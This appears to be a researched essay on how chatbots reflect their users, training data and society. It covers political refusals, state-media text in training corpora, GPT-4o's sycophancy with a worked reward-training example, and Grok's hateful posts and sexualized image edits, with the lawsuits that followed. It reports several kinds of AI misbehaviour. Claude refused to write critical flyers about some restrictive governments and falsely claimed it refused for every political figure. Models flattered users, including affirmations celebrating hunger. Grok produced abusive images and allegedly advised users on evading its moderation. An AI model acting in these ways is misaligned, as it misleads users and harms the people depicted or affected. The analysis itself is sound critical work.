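Developers of chatbots usually promise political neutrality, which is different from matching the public. When the public splits 60–40 on a question, a developer could claim that a model is unbiased because its answers split the same way, because it argues equally well for both sides, or because it declines to take a side. A model that meets one of these standards will usually fail another, so testers must choose a standard before a test of political slant can measure much. Agencies that enforce the 2025 American order on "ideological neutrality" must make the same choice.

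Tests that force a model to pick a lettered answer can also miss how it behaves in conversation. The models that Santurkar and colleagues tested hardly ever chose the option to refuse. But when Durmus and colleagues let the Anthropic model they studied write freely about sex outside marriage, it chose "depends on the situation" and added that it had no personal beliefs on such matters.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested newer models by having them write free-form answers. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. In March 2026 its staff put seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the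 United States). All requests were in English and came from Australia.

When the testers asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a president had done a good job, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of countries. The refusal rate varied widely by company. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be "politically even-handed", and its models often declined to choose. xAI's Grok 4 Fast nearly always gave an opinion.

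The gap appeared when the testers asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. The models refused 14 percent of these requests for the freer countries and 34 percent for the restrictive ones. In five attempts for each leader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always produced a flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles III, and always refused for Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. When it refused a flyer against Turkey's president, it said that it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". That was untrue, but a user who saw only the refusal could not have known. A test of even-handedness between American parties would not have revealed the problem either.

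Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent of the requests for critical material about the restrictive countries and none of those about the freer ones. These refusals did not come from support for the restrictive governments, because when the model gave an opinion on whether to support them, the answer was always no, usually on human rights grounds.

Legal risk to users could reasonably explain some of the caution. The flyer prompt mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and a person who hands out leaflets against the king in Bangkok may go to prison. But a warning about Thai law would have protected that person just as well as a refusal, and would have let them decide. Legal risk also doesn't explain the results for Taiwan well, because Taiwan protects criticism of its authorities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for such criticism, compared with 7.5 percent for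 the other four free countries.

The Oversight Board could not establish the cause of the refusals, and lists biased training data, fine-tuning and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. Whatever the cause, the refusals were avoidable, since Grok 4 Fast wrote all the flyers and limericks. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the study with a US Federal Trade Commission proposal from the same month, aimed at companies that secretly train models to distort facts for ideological reasons. A rule against deliberate distortion would not cover a model that had picked up a foreign government's restrictions by accident.

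### State media in the training data

An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), described the board's study alongside Waight, Yang and colleagues' *State media control influences large language models* (2026), which traces how a government's wording can get into a model. The researchers started with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government-written scripts, and added about 199,000 from an app that promotes official ideology. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long stretches of the same wording.

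About 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 percent, matched. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the matching share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all those sites would leave most of the scripted text in place.

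To test how such text affects a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. They then asked it in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. All three sets made its answers more favorable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answer was more favorable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy.

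Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine people judge which answer was more favorable to the Chinese government. The judges picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time, but only about half the time when the questions had nothing to do with China. Larger models and the newest ones available when the study came out showed the same pattern. In ABC News's example, ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

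Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China even without a script, and the experiment partly supports this, since ordinary web text also shifted the answers. The researchers therefore compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, there was little difference or a slight one in the other direction. This is only a correlation, and the researchers say that no single part of their evidence is decisive, but together with the training experiment it makes a good case that control of the press affects what chatbots tell people. ABC News reports that the researchers wrote in a blog post that they had found no evidence of governments doing this on purpose, but their study gives governments a reason to try.

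The data version of the mirror defense may be true of these answers, because the model repeats what the Chinese text says. But the society version is false, because that text omits what censors removed and repeats what officials wrote. A thousand newspapers printing the same script express one opinion, but training that counts each copy separately treats it as a thousand. The developer decides how much weight to give repeated text. Waight and colleagues warn that a company could hide the difference between languages, for instance by translating every question into English first, without addressing the influence itself.

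State media can still be the right source when the user wants to know what the state says. A historian who asks how Chinese newspapers covered a Party Congress needs the official phrases and a note on their source. The harm arises when a model repeats those phrases to someone who asked whether China is a democracy and who has no way to tell that the wording came partly from a publicity department.

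Opinion polls would not give developers an easy way to correct this. People who can go to prison for insulting their king may not tell a pollster what they think of him, so a model that matched their answers exactly could still reproduce the same restrictions.

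## GPT-4o and agreement with the user

A chatbot can also reflect the person it is talking to. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

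The defense that a model only reflects its users fits this case better than most, because GPT-4o repeated users' opinions back to them and OpenAI had trained it partly on which answers users liked. But OpenAI did not use this defense. It withdrew the update within days and published two accounts in which it blamed its own decisions.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on April 29 and said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". He preferred OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described the training.

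OpenAI fine-tunes a model on sample answers, then has it write its own and scores them with several reward signals, which are numerical ratings of qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behavior depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight each one gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and added newer training data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

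OpenAI had some warning from expert testers, some of whom said that the model felt slightly off. But they were more worried about its tone than about flattery, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying how models mirror users and how users come to depend on them emotionally, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its release process. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned malicious users, whereas a flattering model harms people who mean well. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts.

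The update also went against OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and already discouraged sycophancy. The Decoder had reported in early 2025 that OpenAI wanted a sounding board instead of "a sponge that doles out praise".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to treat problems with personality or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch even when users like the model, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. ChatGPT's behavior changed twice that week while its users stayed much the same, which is hard to explain if the model was only reflecting them.

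### From a mild preference to constant agreement

Even if raters only slightly prefer agreement, training can produce a model that nearly always agrees. The figures below are illustrative, not OpenAI's.

Suppose that raters compare two answers to the same question, one that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, and choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. Developers commonly convert such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward, a number for how good the raters find it. If *d* is the first answer's reward minus the second's, the chance that a rater picks the first is

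1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)).

A 60 percent chance means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the formula gives a reward advantage of *d* = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The developer next trains the model to earn more reward. Training for reward alone can push a model toward strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty weight, *β*, determines how much a departure costs. If the original model agreed with users half the time, and *a* is the share of answers that agree after training, the developer is looking for the *a* that makes this as large as possible:

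*d a* − *β* [*a* ln(*a* / 0.5) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*) / 0.5)].

The first term is the reward gained from agreeing. The part in square brackets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *a* is still one half and grows as *a* moves away from that value. The whole expression is largest when ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *d* / *β*. With a penalty weight of 0.1, *d* / *β* is about 4.05, so the odds of agreement are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model now agrees with the user about 98 percent of the time.

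| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Agreement after training, *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.2 | *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

The model matches the raters only when the penalty weight is 1. At a weight of 0.1, the raters' 60 percent preference for agreement becomes 98 percent agreement by the model. The developer chose the weight. Real training combines many signals and often stops before reaching the maximum, so the effect may be smaller.

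Developers often want this amplification. If 60 percent of raters prefer the clearer of two explanations, users are better off with a model that is always clear than with one that is clear 60 percent of the time. But the same training also amplifies anything else raters favor. A rater who doesn't check the facts may reward agreement with a mistaken user as highly as agreement with a correct one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy partly as tailoring answers to quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of improving the answers.

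Changing the weights given to different signals can also reverse a model's behavior, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened. Suppose a company's main signal scores the disagreeing answer 0.1 higher, while the thumbs-up signal scores the agreeing answer 0.4 higher. If the main signal gets 90 percent of the weight and the thumbs-up signal gets the rest, the disagreeing answer scores 0.05 higher overall, and with a penalty weight of 0.1 the model agrees about 38 percent of the time. If the main signal's weight drops to 70 percent and the users' ratings stay the same, the agreeing answer scores 0.05 higher and the model agrees about 62 percent of the time.

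### What researchers knew before the update

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, had described the problem years earlier. The researchers used a language model to help write introductions for imaginary users, and followed each with a question. One of their models favored smaller government when the user sounded conservative and bigger government when the user sounded liberal. On questions about philosophy and about research on language processing, the largest models gave the answer that suited the user more than 90 percent of the time.

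The models were about as sycophantic before training on ratings as after it. This gives some support to the data version of the defense, because people often write to others who share their views, and a program that predicts text may learn to continue with the same agreement. Ratings are therefore not the only cause of sycophancy, but training on them, which was supposed to make the models good assistants, had not removed it.

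A model that always adopts the user's politics could also pass a test of calibration to public opinion. Suppose 60 percent of its users say they favor a policy and 40 percent say they oppose it, the same split as the public. If the model agrees with all of them, its answers will also split 60 to 40, even though no user hears an opposing view.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants. They judged writing more favorably if the user claimed to like it, and they often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. The paper also examined the human ratings that developers use for training and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views. The paper appeared about a year and a half before OpenAI added its thumbs-up signal.

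### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Early tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models approve of what the user has done, which is harder to check against facts. The paper tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that also supplied material for Delphi. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts.

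Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. For the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. This seems to mean 48 percentage points, since the charts show differences from the human rate, and would put the models at about 87 percent. The models sided with the Reddit posters 51 percent of the time and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful or dishonest acts, which included putting a former supervisor's signature on some work.

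The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases. Someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans and asked if that was okay. The most popular human reply explained that the park had no cans because visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of cans unfortunate.

These figures leave out replies that took no clear side, and for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice counted. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had condemned, so any adviser who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would look lenient. The forum may also be harsher than most people. Even so, half is a high approval rate for these posts, and the researchers report that their findings held when they used paid online workers as judges instead.

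Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had condemned the person but GPT-4o had not, then read a reply that either took their side or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did or to be critical. The preprint released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covered two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants, and put the models' overall excess at 50 percent.

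Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed the average ratings compared with the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
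| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Participant's own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical replies, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read sycophantic ones. People trusted a reply less when it was labeled as coming from an AI system, but the label made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced their judgments.

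Despite these effects, participants preferred the sycophantic replies and rated their quality 9 to 15 percent higher. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the source more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again.

The experiments compared approval with criticism, so they don't show how much of the difference came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured participants' intentions just after one exchange, not whether anyone made up with a friend a month later.

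The 11 models are no longer the newest, but newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic report on how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophancy in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. These figures aren't comparable with those from the Reddit posts, which the researchers had selected because the posters were in the wrong. Definitions of sycophancy also differ. *I would rather be useful than agreeable* (Envoy9, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent, describes a survey of 106 researchers, who broadly agreed that sycophancy is a serious problem but agreed much less about which behaviors count.

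### Are people entitled to what they prefer?

A defender of the April update could argue that the model reflects what users want, as a product should. In these same experiments, people liked the agreeable replies, trusted them and wanted more, and OpenAI's trial users had seemed to like the update too. Adults may choose their own company, the defender could add, and many choose friends who take their side. On this view, a company that trains its model to resist such preferences is deciding what is good for its customers, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

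This is the best argument for the user version, and it is partly right. Someone who has just lost a job may want sympathy for an evening instead of an analysis of what went wrong, and a good friend would offer it. But the argument assumes that people knew what they were choosing. Participants in the experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They seem to have wanted a fair opinion and thought they were getting one, so their high ratings are poor evidence that they would choose flattery if they knew it was flattery.

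A thumbs-up also records only one of the things a person wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, like the smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. A man who has written a novel may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and give that response a thumbs-up, but still want to know about its dull middle chapters before he sends it to publishers. His wish for praise conflicts with his interest in getting the book published, which he himself considers more important.

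In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with the novelist, who will be less pleased after 20 rejections, but it would help less with someone who quarrels with one friend after another while a chatbot tells him he was right each time. He may stay satisfied for years because he never finds out how the advice harmed him.

Anyone who appeals to people's interests over their wishes can use the distinction to override their choices. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a possibility, Mill thinks the bystander should normally warn him and let him decide. A chatbot almost always has time to give a warning. If it tells a woman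 that her business plan leaves out the rent, she can still open the shop. A company that declines to flatter its users is therefore much less paternalistic than the defender suggests. It would be paternalistic if the model refused to help her with the plan until she changed it.

### Adapting the tone without changing the facts

Much of what people like about an agreeable chatbot doesn't require it to agree. A model can give a nervous beginner and an impatient expert the same facts in different words. In the first imagined-dispute experiment, a warm, human-sounding style had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply approved of their behavior had a large effect. Developers could therefore keep the warmth and remove the unearned approval, but a colder style is unlikely to fix the problem.

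The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October of that year contains a good illustration. A user writes that television newscasters can read his thoughts. The Spec rejects a reply that says this makes perfect sense and asks which channels do it most. It approves of one that takes his experience seriously, mentions that minds can find patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what he was thinking. Both replies are friendly, but only the first treats the delusion as true. (Matching a user's tone has its own risks, as xAI found with Grok.)

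Users can sometimes ask for one-sided support knowing that it is one-sided, so giving it doesn't deceive them. A runner who says "Tell me I can do this" before a marathon wants encouragement, not a forecast of her finishing time. But an answer can be unsafe even when the user explicitly asks for it. The request for affirmations about hunger was just as explicit, and granting it could have encouraged someone to starve.

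### The other person in the quarrel

A user can perhaps give up her own claim to an accurate answer, but not other people's. If she has fallen out with her sister and a chatbot persuades her that she has nothing to apologize for, her sister loses an apology and perhaps the relationship. Only the user can rate the answer, so ratings leave out the other people the advice affects, even if every user rates honestly and knows what they want.

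Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain why people became less willing to make amends. A model usually has only one side of the story, and the user may have told it unfairly without meaning to. That is a reason to avoid confident verdicts for or against her. A reply can include a question about how the sister would describe the argument, which takes little effort to answer and prompts the user to consider the sister's side.

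The same problem affects strangers who have an interest in the answer, such as someone who relies on a forged signature or the next visitor to a park with trash hanging from a tree. The claim that people are entitled to what they prefer is therefore strongest when the answer affects only the user, and much weaker for advice about other people.

### OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec

The Model Spec that OpenAI published on October 29, 2026 comes close to Mill's position. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the document on five values: doing what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. Although doing what people intend comes first, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants,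 in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can point out what he may have overlooked and help him think it over, but it should not act as if he has already made the decision it predicts he will reach. He is entitled to send the email, but that does not entitle him to be told it is good, and defenders of the April update would have to conflate the two claims.

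Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that "care" in the new Spec includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, which would cover the absent sister as well as the user. The 2025 version already barred models from returning a user's romantic feelings with talk of a special connection, or encouraging someone to give up on friends who didn't understand him. Users could not override this rule.

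Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the new version is much like the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. One difficult case is the woman who was deciding whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a nursing home against his wishes. Suppose she has now moved him and asks only to hear that she did the right thing. If her reasons were good, the model can say so and add that the choice was hard. It should not tell her he will be happy there if she has just described him crying every evening. If he could still come home, his interests are a reason to raise that possibility, even though she did not ask and may not like hearing it.

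Training also has to produce a model that follows the written policy. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update, but the company still released the update. In OpenAI's tests before the October 2026 revision, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for following the Spec as a whole.

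## Grok and the claim that users are responsible

GPT-4o learned to agree with users partly from their ratings, without anyone at OpenAI telling it to flatter them. By contrast, xAI's chatbot Grok copied its users in July 2025 because the company had instructed it to. Six months later, when Grok made sexualized pictures of real people, Elon Musk said that it only did what users asked. Courts in several countries are now considering versions of that argument. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the business became SpaceXAI and then, in October, SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

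### An instruction to match the tone

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X answered users with antisemitic and extremist messages. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The faulty version ran for about 16 hours before xAI withdrew it.

Willison (2025) quotes an explanation in which xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines sometimes overrode the values it had meant Grok to follow. When a thread already contained hate speech, Grok reinforced it instead of refusing to join in.

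The company identified the lines partly through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system and see what changes. As an invented example, suppose engineers replay the same 100 hostile threads to the same model, and 40 replies are hateful with all three lines, 4 without the line about reflecting the post, and 1 without any of the three. The users' posts are identical each time, so they cannot explain the drop from 40 to 1. Engineers also need to test the lines in combination, since a line that has little effect by itself may have a large one alongside another.

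The same method would show that the users mattered too. If the engineers kept all three lines but replayed friendly threads about gardening, the hateful replies would presumably disappear. Many of those replies probably required both a hostile thread and xAI's instruction. The claim that Grok had reflected its users was therefore largely true, but it did not excuse xAI, which had instructed Grok to reflect them.

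The explanation is also incomplete, because the three lines show why Grok's behavior changed that week but not why its training had left it so easy to push into praising Hitler. A better-trained model might have matched a hostile user's tone by becoming blunt or sarcastic, without going that far.

### "Only according to user requests"

Around December 29, 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the site. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), from a Dutch case against xAI, describes what followed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Not all sexualized images are illegal, but even a small fraction of 3 million would mean many victims. On January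 9 the company limited the feature to paying users, and on January 14 X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

That month, Musk said Grok generates images "only according to user requests". Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* reports that an X account friendly to him had compared criticism of Grok to "blaming a pen for writing something bad". Musk replied that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

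Musk is right that the pictures began with users' requests, but his claim works as an excuse only if users also decided what Grok produced. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) includes another post from that January, in which Musk explained that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" but not of real ones. Pen makers have no such rules about what their customers write. Grok produced a requested picture only if the model's training and xAI's filters allowed it.

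Musk also helped publicize the feature. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026; CSAM means child sexual abuse material), he had Grok put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and commented "perfect". He was free to joke about himself, but in doing so he showed a very large audience what Grok would do with a photograph.

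### xAI's suits against users

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images of children. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports that the complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's warning about consequences. Another suit followed in August, and by late November the company was suing at least two people in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026).

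xAI wants Harwood to pay what it may lose if his alleged victims sue it. It relies on an indemnity clause in its terms, which requires users to cover the company's losses from their misuse. Such a claim makes sense only if xAI might have to pay the victims. Suppose a court orders xAI to pay a victim $1 million, and the user must repay xAI but has only $50,000. xAI loses $950,000. If the user alone were liable, the victim would go without that money. So the dispute over xAI's liability is partly about who bears the loss when a guilty user can't pay, and a contract between xAI and its user can't settle that for a victim who never signed it.

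In its complaint, xAI also cites its enforcement record. It says it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which led to at least 244 arrests. Such reports matter because the company may be the only party not involved in the crime that can see it. But Techdirt also describes a lawsuit against xAI alleging that a man chose Grok to make abuse images of his stepdaughter because it was less restrictive than other models. According to the suit, the company reported only the original photograph and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and for data that would have helped identify him. No court has ruled on these allegations.

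### Jess Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued xAI at the High Court on June 3, 2026. She says that users used Grok to make pictures of her in a bikini and a video of her being prepared for a sexual assault. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, reports that Asato is suing for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, arguing that xAI is liable even though users wrote the prompts.

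In its written defense, dated October 29, the company makes two main arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). It says it removed the video and other images that broke its rules. It also argues that the pictures it left up are so obviously artificial and implausible that Asato could not reasonably expect privacy in them. The second argument has some merit, because a fake reveals no fact about her body. But the Court of Appeal said in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that information can be private whether or not it is true, although that case concerned a book that readers were meant to believe. The argument also fits badly with a mirror defense, because someone or something had to make up a fictional picture, and the user may have supplied only a photograph and a few words.

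The company's second argument is that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replied that the company wants to hold users responsible even though, by her account, it admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests "to add its own graphic details", pulled images from the internet and published the results from an account it controls.

If she is right, the sentence about prompts is true, since users decided what to type, but it doesn't address her objection to the pictures. Those depended on the typed request, the software's rewriting of it, the model and the decision to post the result. Rewriting can be innocent, since a short prompt often gives a poor picture, and other image generators do it too. But when the software adds sexual details, the company can't attribute those details to the user.

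Data protection law puts the main duties on a "controller", meaning whoever decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to use personal data. A user who uploads a woman's photograph to humiliate her decides why it is used and the company decides how, so they could both be controllers. The Amsterdam court treated xAI as a controller, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*. The court followed the approach of *Russmedia*, a December 2025 judgment in which the European Union's highest court held that platforms share responsibility for sensitive personal data in their users' posts. Grok's position is weaker than an ordinary platform's because its software made the pictures. Neither ruling binds the High Court, which has not yet decided Asato's claim.

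### Virginia, Oregon and the private suits

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over Grok's images. They sued SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both states rely on consumer protection law. Baltimore did the same when it sued in March (Insurance Journal, 2026). Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and hid risks. Oregon makes similar allegations and adds that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Popular AI puts the maximum penalty for each willful violation at $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Both cases were unresolved in early December.

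The states' claim about misleading the public does not depend on who made the pictures, because a company that advertises protections it knows to be weak has made a false statement of its own. Oregon's additional claim is harder to prove, because a court has to decide how much protection the product should have had.

SpaceXSI responded on X that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that the people who tried to make it had deliberately broken the rules, "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company also said that it had promptly tightened its protections, in a statement quoted at length in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that the company had considered the lack of safety measures "a feature, not a bug". Virginia alleges that its investigators found the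 moderation inconsistent and that Grok itself advised users on getting around it, which, if proven, would mean that the product helped some of the users who evaded the safeguards.

In January, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI about the images. According to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, they acknowledged that "bad actors" were involved and that other AI platforms had similar problems, but still faulted xAI for making such images easy to produce and for building explicit content into its models.

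More than a dozen suits by individuals raise the question of authorship more directly. In late September, a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. Three teenagers from Tennessee have also sued in California. Miller (2026) notes in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that their case could test Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post.

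Section 230 covers only material from someone else, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing material as a creator. A platform that helped create a picture therefore can't claim protection just because a user helped too. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court applied this to a roommate-finding site. The site lost its protection for questions that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation, but kept it for a blank box where users could write anything. Grok also offers users a blank box, but it makes a new picture from what they type. That looks like creating something "in part", though no court has settled the point for image generators.

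### Why a guilty user does not clear the maker

The user version of the defense assumes that any blame placed on the user reduces the company's share. Damages can be divided that way, but blame can't. If two men steal a piano that neither could lift alone, each is fully guilty of the theft. Similarly, someone who has Grok undress a colleague in a photo is fully to blame for it, even if xAI was reckless, and his malice doesn't make xAI any less reckless.

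The defense does have a serious legal idea behind it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained that when courts trace a harm back to its causes, they usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed act. If a man buys a kitchen knife and kills his neighbor with it, the shop did not cause the death. Without such a limit, everyone who makes a useful thing would be responsible for whatever anyone did with it.

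The limit does not protect people who were supposed to guard against the act that happened. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief took some jewelry, and the English Court of Appeal made the decorator pay for it. The thief acted freely, but locking the door is meant to stop thieves. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), by contrast, the owners of an empty Scottish cinema were not liable when vandals started a fire there that spread to neighboring buildings. The owners hadn't known that vandals had been lighting fires inside.

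xAI had much more warning than the owners of the cinema. On August 14, 2025, a coalition of consumer groups sent American officials the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), which warned that the image generator's "Spicy" mode could break laws on intimate images made without consent. X let users edit one another's photographs with Grok four and a half months later. In a second letter in January, Winters (2026), who works for the federation, blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company. By then they hardly needed foresight, since the pictures were appearing on their own site.

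Preventing most of the abusive images seems to have been feasible, though preventing all of them would have been very hard. X announced its block on revealing edits of real people 16 days after the launch, and could have delayed the feature until the block was ready. Users would have lost a few weeks of harmless photo editing. The block was far from complete, but that is a poor reason for launching with less protection. The Guardian got around it within two days, and Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualized images even when they explicitly warned that the subjects did not consent.

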